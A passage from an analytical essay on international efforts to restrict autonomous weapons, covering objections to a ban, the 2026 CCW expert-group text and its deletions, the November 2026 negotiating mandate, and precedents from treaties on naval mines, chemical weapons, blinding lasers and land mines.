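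Legal review does not solve the problem, because each state reviews its own weapons, and Russia considers it futile to develop a universal mandatory procedure. The quality of a review therefore depends on how much time and information a government gives its lawyers. In September 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty for a gun that a soldier aims, but it is very little for software that picks its own targets, unless engineers have already done the testing that the lawyers need. In the same memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is reasonable for troops under drone attack but puts pressure on the reviewers.

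### Does any army want an uncontrollable weapon?

Another objection to the promise is that it is unnecessary because an uncontrollable weapon would be useless. Commanders want to know where a weapon will strike and to be able to stop it when plans change. Above all, they don't want it to attack friendly troops. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets in the future, but he told a conference in 2026 that people must be confident "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend" (AP). The United States, Russia, Israel and India did not make this argument in their 2024 submissions, perhaps because it fits badly with their praise for autonomy. It is more common among people who doubt that China's five-part ban would accomplish anything.

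It is almost impossible to dispute that armies have no use for a weapon that nobody can stop, supervise, predict or contain. But if they have no use for it, they lose nothing by promising not to develop or use it. Its uselessness is a reason to think the promise unimportant, not a reason to refuse it.

The argument is much weaker for weapons that people can control in some ways and not in others, because armies regularly give up some control to gain something they want more, most clearly speed. Suppose a warship detects eight missiles 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to check each target before the gun fires, the officer can check only five, and three missiles get through. The captain will sensibly switch the gun to automatic, giving up the human check on every shot to avoid losing the ship, even though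 nobody on board wanted an uncontrollable weapon.

Giving up the check adds little risk at sea, since few things in the gun's path are worth protecting. The same reasoning could lead a battery commander on land to give it up in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Patriot, which the United States offers as an example of autonomy without legal controversy, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after misclassifying them as missiles, killing three airmen. People were supervising the batteries and could have switched them off, so hardly any proposed ban would have covered them. But the incidents show that an army can keep using a weapon for good military reasons while its crews have less control than they believe.

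In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg saw the document and described it in a story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine looks ahead. But a military that thinks it may need completely autonomous systems does not regard them as useless. The doctrine also refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

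Jamming creates the same temptation. An army that buys a drone able to finish its attack after an enemy cuts the radio link is choosing a weapon that stays useful when control is lost, without choosing to lose control. In a heavily jammed area, though, control may be lost most of the time.

A shortage of operators may have a similar effect. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and it should begin operating by October 2027. Even if the command keeps human supervision, fifty operators supervising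 a thousand armed drones would each have twenty video feeds to watch and would not see much of any of them.

Armies may also unintentionally build a weapon they cannot control. Engineers may believe they understand a targeting program until it encounters a kind of terrain on which nobody tested it. The uselessness argument depends on armies being able to recognise an uncontrollable weapon and then rejecting it. A commitment that covered development would at least oblige them to check whether they can control what they build.

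### Would a ban forbid better weapons?

The most serious objection is the American worry that a broad rule would also prohibit weapons that spare civilians, because it would then harm the people it is meant to protect. A commander who is forbidden to use a missile that finds an enemy launcher by itself might instead shell the whole neighbourhood around it.

Russia makes a similar claim in stronger terms, saying it is "commonly known" that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators, but it offers no figures. It argues that these weapons can reduce the harm that comes from operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state, and their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Exhaustion, panic and hatred do lead soldiers to kill the wrong people. But moral beliefs also lead soldiers to hold their fire when an attack would be lawful but cruel, and replacing soldiers with machines would remove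 that restraint too.

Claims about accuracy often combine the ability to hit a chosen object with the ability to choose the right one. Guided weapons are far better than unguided ones at hitting the chosen object, but a missile can fly through the intended window and still hit the wrong house. The American examples mostly concern hitting the chosen object, or else involve targets such as incoming missiles, which are easy to tell apart from most other things in the sky. They provide much less support for claims that a drone could accurately search a town for armed men.

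The complaint about vagueness is partly about drafting, which negotiators can fix. Several states have suggested excluding existing air and missile defences by name, arguing that these are defensive and run on fixed rules instead of probabilities. A ban could also refer to what a weapon does, such as continuing to attack outside the area its commander set, without mentioning AI. That would answer most of India's worry about stigma, since no civilian technology depends on weapons being able to exceed their limits. Norway told the September meeting that negotiators could settle the open questions while writing the instrument. The governments that object to vague wording would have more influence over it if they joined those negotiations.

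Some conflict would remain even with careful drafting. A weapon that uses trained software might kill fewer civilians than artillery in most battles and still behave in ways that nobody can explain. A strict rule on predictability would forbid it, and some people might die as a result. The governments that rely on this argument have published little evidence that such a weapon exists. A treaty could allow for the possibility by permitting a weapon once its users had shown in realistic trials that they knew what it would attack.

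### If rivals do not keep the promise

Governments also fear giving up a weapon that an enemy keeps. American doctrine lists adversaries' advances as one of two reasons the United States might adopt completely autonomous systems. Singapore shares the hope for binding rules, but it argued in September 2026 that a treaty would have little effect if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out.

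The treaty would be ineffective without the military powers, which is a good reason to want them in it but a weaker reason for them to refuse, because their own absence would be the cause. If a rival might join and then cheat, much would depend on inspection, which would be difficult for a weapon whose autonomy is mostly software.

The fear of cheating also conflicts with the claim that uncontrollable weapons are useless. If they are useless, a rival who secretly builds them has wasted its money, and the states that kept their promise have lost nothing. If cheating would bring a real advantage, armies do have a reason to want these weapons, so a promise to give them up is not empty. A government can call a machine that attacks at random useless and still fear that a rival will secretly build a fast, jam-proof drone, but it cannot consistently use both arguments against the same ban.

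### Why restraint might suit the military powers

In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the political scientist Frank Sauer explains that the CCW talks are so difficult partly because the military value of autonomy is hard to give up while arms control is in decline. He still argues for a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control, because he thinks the strategic and ethical risks of autonomy outweigh its military benefits, even for the military powers themselves.

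One risk is escalation. Sauer cites a 2004 warning by the physicist Jürgen Altmann that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait. If one removes the human check from its guns and missiles, it gains perhaps ten seconds over the other. The second navy then removes its own check, and the advantage disappears, but both now depend on software that could mistake a flock of birds or a faulty signal for an attack. The two fleets could start firing at each other before either government has decided to fight.

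Another risk is that the weapons will spread. The powers that develop them first will not keep a monopoly for long, and cheap autonomous weapons may help weaker opponents more than they help a country that already has the best aircraft and ships. Hegseth makes nearly the same observation, attributing the spread of cheap, precise strikes to inexpensive computing and commercial manufacturing, but he concludes that the United States must build more such weapons itself. The Straits Times reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia. A large military power could reasonably take that figure as a reason to buy drones, to limit what drones may do, or both.

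Sauer's argument is more persuasive about escalation than about proliferation. A treaty between governments would not prevent an armed group from putting recognition software on a commercial drone, though it could stop states from making and selling better ones. The argument is also less persuasive to a government that expects to stay ahead, which will rely on the ten seconds and give little weight to the day its rival catches up. Even a government that Sauer convinces has a reason to hesitate, because the worst outcome for either navy is to be the only one that kept the human check.

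## What states agreed in Geneva in 2026 and what they removed

In September 2026, governments that feared being the only ones to hold back had to agree on a text. The expert group decides by consensus, so everything that stayed in its report had to be acceptable to Russia, Israel and the United States as well as Austria and Brazil. The report is therefore good evidence of which definition of a forbidden weapon governments will agree to, at least in a text without legal force. Just before the end, France reminded the others that they were not writing a treaty, and Turkey joined the consensus only on that understanding.

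### The draft of December 2025

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced the rolling text in 2024. At the start of the final year, the parties knew the version of 18 December 2025 best. In den Bosch also explained his changes to observers at an online meeting in January (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

That draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems covered any combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It covered such a system even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets or an army used it only to damage objects. States could still exclude certain types of system later.

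The draft's prohibitions were much narrower than its scope. It repeated the existing bans on attacking civilians and on weapons that nobody can use lawfully. It also prohibited using a system if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of use. An army has to be able to do both, so the ban would apply to a contagious agent whose spread the army can foresee but not limit.

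Because of the phrase about circumstances, this ban applies to particular uses of a weapon. It would prohibit using the erratic drone over a town but might allow using it in mid-ocean.

The ban covers two of the four meanings of "uncontrollable", unpredictable behaviour and unlimited effects. The draft dealt with stopping and supervising a weapon more gently, through measures that states "should" take to keep control. They should:

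- operate the system under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make on its own;
- prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
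- confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

None of these includes a numerical value. The deactivation measure would also allow a weapon that nobody can call back if it has a self-destruct timer.

Unlike China's test, the draft treated learning in the field as a risk in any autonomous weapon. But its measure on learning referred only to mission parameters. Suppose a drone has orders to attack trucks in a valley, and its software keeps adjusting what it recognises as a truck. Even if the drone begins to attack buses, a lawyer could argue that it complies because its orders have not changed.

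Read literally, "military objects" excludes soldiers, so the measure would have kept autonomous weapons from targeting people, as the ICRC wants. But the drafters may have meant "military objectives", a legal term that is often used to include soldiers.

Two other provisions in the draft applied before a weapon was used. Under the first, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. Under the second, states had to take all the prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of these systems. Anyone seeking a commitment not to develop uncontrollable weapons would have started from these two provisions.

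### What a system is capable of

The group held its last meeting from 31 August to 4 September. It spent much of the first two days on the characterisation in paragraph 25, including China's request to limit it to systems designed to kill people.

The chair settled the matter against China's position on 4 September, hours before adoption, by recording how the group understood the paragraph. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. A system's purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none.

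For example, a drone's manual might require the operator to confirm every target, while its software can finish an attack alone if the radio link fails. If coverage depended on purpose, the manufacturer could exclude the drone through the wording of the manual. Under the chair's reading, the text covers both this drone and naval guns that shoot down missiles. The guns' owners lose little, because fitting the text's description does not by itself make a system prohibited.

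Capability can also change quickly, since a remotely piloted drone with a camera and a fast processor may need only a software update to select targets itself. The chair's statement leaves open whether such a drone is "capable" of doing so before the update.

Governments also argued about whether the characterisation should mention lethal force, as Israel and Greece wanted. Belgium replied that this could exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed not to kill, and called the earlier acceptance of the word "lethal" a major concession, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September. Switzerland had suggested the words "with force" as a compromise. New Zealand was willing to consider mentioning lethality if it referred to what the weapon can do, regardless of the outcome of a particular attack.

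The chair largely addressed New Zealand's concern by reading "is capable of" as applying to the manner of engagement too. On that reading, a drone that can kill is still covered when its mission is to damage an empty bridge.

### The exclusion for targets that people have chosen

The paragraph the group debated in 2026 also contained an exclusion that was not in the December draft. Under this exclusion, a system falls outside the characterisation if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". Germany mentioned fire-and-forget systems, which need no guidance after launch, as the kind of weapon it covers.

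Much depends on what counts as a specific group. Norway's example of a single specific target was a vehicle with a particular number plate, and its example of a specific group was a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road. Three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, because they do not share a place and time. The chair's recorded understanding was similar. He gave the example of a particular formation that the personnel had identified, and said that a category within which the system picks its own targets does not qualify.

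Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would require people to have chosen each member of the group. It argued that human control should not end with defining a category (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 31 August). Panama, Colombia and the ICRC also favoured that wording, but on the final evening the chair was still explaining the wording "specific group of targets".

Ireland raised a more serious problem, calling the exclusion a loophole. An operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed applying the exclusion only if people had also determined when and in what circumstances the attack would happen.

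Some states raised practical objections to that proposal. Israel argued that it matters who chooses the target, not when the weapon strikes it. China pointed out that armies have had passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that nobody using one can know in advance when it will engage. Singapore added that a commander can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them, because the weather and the enemy may change. It suggested requiring commanders to take the anticipated circumstances into account, and South Korea agreed.

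These objections show that Brazil's wording needed work, but they do not address Ireland's point. Suppose an officer identifies six ammunition trucks at noon and releases drones that will follow and attack them within the next three hours. By two o'clock the crews have unloaded the ammunition and are using the trucks to evacuate the wounded. The drones still fall under the exclusion, because a person chose that group of trucks. The chair's recorded understanding of the phrase does not mention time.

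Humanitarian law would still require the officer to take feasible precautions. But if the drones are outside the characterisation, the text's measures on area, duration and deactivation do not apply to them. A weapon that nobody can recall may therefore fall outside those measures because somebody named its targets at the start. New Zealand wanted governments to read the exclusion narrowly, so that such weapons would not be exempt from otherwise relevant safeguards.

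The exclusion also fits badly with a promise about development, because it depends on whether a person chose the target on a particular mission, and a prototype has not yet been used on one. The fairest reading is that the text covers a capable prototype and excludes the finished weapon only on missions where people choose the targets. A developer might answer that the army will use the weapon only on such missions, but that would make coverage depend on the weapon's stated purpose, which the chair had ruled out.

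### The last two days

On the morning of 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft and announced that he had deleted the former paragraph 34. This was very probably the December provision on manufacturing and stockpiling, since Austria said the deleted paragraph "contained manufacturing and other issues". The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and that he feared "should" would weaken obligations states already have (United Nations, 2026). He left the subject for possible future negotiations.

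Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not try to reverse it. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum substantive basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. The United States said the draft handled the combination of prohibitions and regulation well, and that the main work left was to state the law accurately.

The group kept cutting the draft anyway. On 3 September Armenia welcomed its safeguards on reliability, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to reliability, so the group must have made that change in roughly the last day and a half. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

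The chair stopped the clock on Friday evening so that the group could continue past its deadline. He therefore dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister made the agreement public on Saturday, before the text was available. UNODA lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

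Human Rights Watch lists what the final version lost:

- references to design and development;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- references to international law as a whole, which it narrows to humanitarian law.

### What the cuts do to a promise not to develop

The most damaging change was the removal of design and development. Under the December draft, engineers would have had to consider the limits on area, duration and deactivation while designing the weapon. If those limits apply only to use, a company can leave out the radio receiver that would let people abort an attack, and nobody has to consider control until years later, when an officer must decide whether to launch. By then the army has paid for the weapon and may have nothing else to use.

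Without the paragraph on manufacturing, a government could also build, store and sell a weapon that it could never lawfully use. The deleted paragraph was the only provision in the December draft that would have made possessing such a weapon wrong in itself. It would still have been a weak promise, because it covered only weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and most weapons can be used lawfully somewhere.

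Legal reviews partly make up for what states removed. Turkey referred to them in its reservations of 4 September, so the text still included them that evening. States can review a weapon while it is under development, but the review assesses whether using the weapon would be unlawful. It does not oblige a government to stop work on a weapon merely because people could not control it well.

In 2026, states added four terms that were not in the December draft (predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability) and then removed them. Engineers can examine all four before an army uses a weapon. They can measure in trials how often it fails (reliability) and whether it does what they forecast (predictability). They can also check whether anyone can explain its choices (explainability) and whether its records connect a strike to particular data, software and human decisions (traceability).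 Without these terms, a reviewer has much less to test a prototype against.

The chair told the group on 3 September that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning. He probably meant these four words. The complaint is accurate, since no treaty on the conduct of war defines "explainability", but negotiators could have answered it by writing definitions. Instead, they replaced the idea with a looser one. Presenting the report a week later, the chair described a requirement that people can understand how these systems are used and what effects to expect in different circumstances (UN transcript).

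Deleting the ethics language removes less. The December draft called only for "due regard" for ethical considerations when assessing the legal obligations that apply to a system, which would have stopped few, if any, weapons programmes. But it was the only text a government could have cited to object to a weapon that is lawful and works as intended, such as a gun that reliably shoots only enemy soldiers. A commitment based on the September text could rule out a weapon only on the grounds that it is illegal.

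The narrowing to humanitarian law matters most outside war, where human rights law governs how police use force. The September text would not restrict a government that developed an autonomous weapon for its border guards. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so its parties may never have agreed to cover such uses. The chair's summary also refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly broader than Human Rights Watch's description.

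### What survived

The final text probably still includes the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The ban was in paragraph 32 of the July draft, which the ICRC singled out for support. On the last evening, Turkey listed paragraph 32 among those containing a "must". Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

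The text also still seems to cover in-service changes, since Turkey wanted it on record that a related paragraph allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. The chair's summary mentions measures for exercising control but does not list them, and Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on area and duration among the cuts.

The requirement of human control remained, but its word order changed. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September both the chair and Turkey spoke of "control and human judgment", in which "human" strictly describes only the judgment. The change may be accidental, and Human Rights Watch still reads the phrase as requiring human control. But Russia wrote in 2024 that an "upper-level control system" could deactivate a weapon, and the new word order would suit a government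 with that view.

The legal definition fared best among the rival definitions. Governments accepted a broad characterisation of autonomous weapons and forbade those that an army could not use lawfully. They rejected predictability as a separate standard for machines, accepting it only as far as the law already requires it. The characterisation does not include China's requirement that a weapon be unstoppable and able to evolve. The campaigners' proposed ban on targeting people does not appear in the chair's summary or among the positive elements that Human Rights Watch lists.

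Negotiating by consensus makes a ban limited to unlawful weapons more likely, because a government that believes its own weapons are lawful can accept such a ban without giving anything up. A ban based on another feature, such as software that nobody can explain, would force each government to check its own arsenal before agreeing.

### The mandate of November 2026

The September report recommended that the Review Conference, where the parties take stock of the CCW every five years, consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Before the last session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 parties to the CCW. By the end of the session there were 76, including 70 parties, so a majority of the parties were ready to negotiate.

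Austria warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian. The United States proposed five years, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

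When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, so the parties had to continue informally. That Thursday, Russian delegates repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks, and that the American delegates, though reluctant to accept a binding treaty, wanted a statement that everyone could support (Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*).

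The parties reached agreement shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, and one option is a binding protocol.

The conference's Swiss president said some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak). He expected the work to clarify which weapons can be prohibited under humanitarian law and which can only be regulated, so existing law would again be the test for what to prohibit.

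Under the previous mandate, the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument should be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group will now write the instrument itself and must take a position on whether it should be binding. Both changes are gains for supporters of a treaty, but the group can take that position only by consensus, so a government that opposes a treaty can prevent the group from recommending one.

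Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible (Anews). The ICRC regretted that states did not agree to start negotiations immediately. Both reactions are fair, but the headlines claiming that the talks simply collapsed were wrong.

### Where France and Germany stood

Press reports disagree about the positions of France and Germany, whose support would matter because both make advanced weapons. Antena 3, relaying the Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as states that opposed a new binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement. But the same article also reports that European and NATO states expressed support for or openness to a new protocol. HeadTopics reports that France was seeking support for a mix of binding provisions and non-binding measures.

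The official record from September is consistent with any of the press accounts. France told the expert group on 3 September that it could live with the text, calling it a compilation of elements that could constitute an instrument, and said that states could refine it later. Germany asked for a broad characterisation and said it would be flexible if others were. Both statements concern what the text should contain.

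The reports may be partly compatible. If a government wanted binding prohibitions alongside voluntary measures, a campaigner who wanted everything to be binding could see it as an opponent of a treaty, while a delegation that wanted nothing to be binding could see it as a supporter. The European working paper of 2022, which France and Germany sponsored, proposed a commitment not to develop certain weapons but did not specify whether that commitment would be legally binding. It would be wrong to count France or Germany firmly on one side.

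### The vote of 163 states

In October 2026, a few weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. No state has a veto in the committee.

The figure is much higher than the roughly 100 states that wanted a binding negotiating mandate in November (Mediafax's *Roboți ucigași. ONU vrea reguli privind armele autonome până în 2028*). One reason is that the United Nations has 193 members and the CCW only 128 parties. A vote in the First Committee also commits a government to little, because the committee's resolutions are not binding and a government can vote for negotiations before deciding what it would sign. The ICRC treats the vote as a call that the CCW's parties must now find a way to answer.

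The 163 votes show that few states oppose negotiating, but the governments that cast them may not share a definition of the weapons to be forbidden, and some may be unwilling to promise not to develop them. The chair suggested in September that the reference to manufacturing might return in later negotiations. Over the next two years, any of the 128 parties can propose restoring it, and any of them can block it again.

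## How earlier treaties defined forbidden weapons

In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that using chemical or biological weapons was contrary to international law, partly because their effects are "often uncontrollable and unpredictable" (quoted in Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*). Governments have since banned both kinds of weapon, but neither treaty includes uncontrollability in its definition. Both define the weapons mainly by what the owner intends to do with the substance, so applying the definitions doesn't require predicting how the substance would spread.

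The expert group has two years to write its instrument, and it could borrow from the treaties on chemical weapons, sea mines, blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions. Only the cluster munitions treaty relies mainly on a list of technical features, so governments can ban a weapon without such a list. It is less clear that any of these treaties' methods would work for weapons that people cannot control.

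### Sea mines after their user loses control

The oldest rule, on naval mines, is the closest to a test of control. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports damaged both fleets, and merchant ships kept hitting them after the war. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), which summarises a workshop of legal experts, recounts that the dominant naval powers then wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones. Rising naval powers refused because they wanted mines for blockades and for slowing pursuers.

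Their compromise was Hague Convention VIII of 1907. In the text published by the US State Department, governments concede that it is "impossible to forbid" automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and restrict their use instead. Navies may lay unanchored mines only if the mines become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control ...". An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. According to Chatham House, the hour gave a warship time to escape its pursuer while limiting the danger to innocent ships that came along later.

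This rule is workable because it applies to the mine itself. A navy can release a mine in a test basin, wait an hour and check whether it still fires, without knowing who will lay it or where. This kind of rule would suit a promise not to develop a weapon, which needs a test that engineers can apply to a prototype. The 1907 convention restricts only how navies lay and use these weapons, though governments with older mines also undertook to convert them "as soon as possible".

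The convention does not define control, however, so it is unclear when the hour begins. Chatham House's summary describes the limit in one place as an hour after laying and in another as an hour after control ends. For a mine that drifts away at once, the two are the same. But a captain who stays beside his mines, ready to recover them, could say the hour has not started. The problem would be worse with a drone, because its operator might say control ended when jamming cut the radio link, while the general who approved its target list might say it never ended.

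Lawyers also disagree about which mines the convention covers. Many modern mines lie on the seabed and respond to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure rather than to contact. Chatham House considers these outside the convention, though subject to customary law. Truver (2014), in *An Act of War?*, thinks the convention's rules would apply to them too. The word "contact" described nearly every mine in 1907, but it became outdated much sooner than the idea of control did. Sweden later proposed a CCW protocol on naval mines but found little support.

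A more general version of the rule avoids this problem. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) lists the basic principles that a manual on naval warfare draws from the convention and customary law. One is that belligerents must keep some control over the mines they deploy or be able to make a mine safe if they lose control of it. This principle does not mention a trigger or a number of minutes, so negotiators could apply it to drones with very little rewriting.

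Negotiators would have to decide how to treat weapons that choose targets well. Chatham House's summary suggests that a mine that can discriminate between targets need not become inactive when it breaks loose, because its owner should have programmed it to attack only legitimate ones. A drone manufacturer could make the same argument. If negotiators accepted it, they would be judging weapons by their accuracy instead of by whether people can control them.

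The convention applies only when every belligerent is a party, and it has apparently never strictly applied in any war since 1907. Chatham House says, however, that its rules now bind all states as customary law. Navies have often ignored those rules. Truver describes the law of naval mining as perhaps "honored more in their breach than observance", citing indiscriminate mining by Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces laid three mines off the Libyan port of Misrata, and one drifted free before a British minehunter arrived.

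Countries can build mines that comply, though. The United States mined North Vietnamese waters in 1972, and when its navy went to clear the mines the next year, most had already become harmless on their own.

Iran reportedly mined the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 from small boats whose crews did not record where they put the mines. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* argues that Iran broke its duty to make the mines harmless, because nobody can disarm a mine they cannot find. But an expert on undersea warfare told DW that it was not certain there were any mines in the strait, although by June Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) assumed they would have to be cleared. Some mines reportedly drifted. Whether Iran broke the rules on drifting mines depends on whether those were still live.

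### Chemicals and their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty. The convention treats all such chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

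The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A water company may therefore keep chlorine to disinfect a city's supply, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it in a bomb. Quantity can also reveal that an owner's purpose is not a permitted one. A laboratory could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes.

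Because the definition does not depend on a list, it also covers poisons that chemists had not invented in 1993. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* says that a chemical intended for weapons counts as a chemical weapon even if the convention does not name it. The convention also has lists, known as schedules, of the chemicals that inspectors monitor. These lists do not define what is forbidden, so governments can keep them detailed and technical without creating a loophole whenever somebody invents a new compound.

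The main dispute has been over law enforcement. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare, so its legality depends on who uses it and why. The rule was less clear for stronger chemicals that act on the central nervous system. In 2002 Russian forces used such chemicals to end a siege at a Moscow theatre, and 129 hostages died, according to a US government statement carried by Lokmat Times. Russia argued in 2018 that the convention does not regulate the use of these chemicals as aerosols for law enforcement.

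In December 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10 to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which treats that use as inconsistent with law enforcement and names 52 co-sponsors. The parties took nineteen years after the siege to settle the scope of one exception, and they could do so only because their conference can vote. If the CCW adopted a protocol with a similar exception, any one party could prevent the others from clarifying it.

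The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record than the 1907 convention, although its record has worsened. Britain told the other parties in November 2026 that the treaty had helped eliminate entire declared stockpiles (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). It also said that the norm against chemical weapons was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the treaty, and it blamed Russia above all, partly for using a nerve agent in England in 2018.

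The same week, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using riot-control gas in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* reports that OPCW-approved laboratories had found CS, a form of tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench. The laboratories did not identify who had used it. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of munitions containing riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022. In a speech reported in TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Russia's ambassador denied the charge and accused Ukraine of using riot-control chemicals itself. Since each government accuses the other of the same violation, their dispute seems to be about what happened rather than what the treaty forbids.

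### Lasers designed to blind

The CCW's 1995 protocol uses a much narrower purpose test. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It defines blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves a person with less than 20/200 vision in both eyes.

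The narrow wording made agreement easier, because armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Human Rights Watch points out that lasers also remain common in medicine, despite fears that a ban would hold back peaceful uses. Their continued use helps answer India's worry about stigma.

But the definition leaves a lot out. If a laser designed to destroy the sight on a tank also blinds the gunner, the protocol does not prohibit this, because the blinding is incidental. A laser designed to blind people who are looking through binoculars may not be covered either, because binoculars enhance their vision. Lawyers would usually have to infer the designer's intention from specifications, tests and instructions, most of which the manufacturer controls.

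No army appears to have used a weapon that clearly meets the protocol's definition. Human Rights Watch presents the protocol as a success, the first time that governments prohibited an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it. The ban may have been easy to keep, since few armies relied on such lasers. The protocol is also a poor model for a commitment on development, because it covers only use and transfer, so a government can design, test and store a blinding laser without breaking it.

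### What sets off a land mine

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine by its trigger. It covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill people. The definition does not depend on how much explosive the mine holds or whether it contains a computer. The ICRC reused nearly the same wording in August 2026 for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

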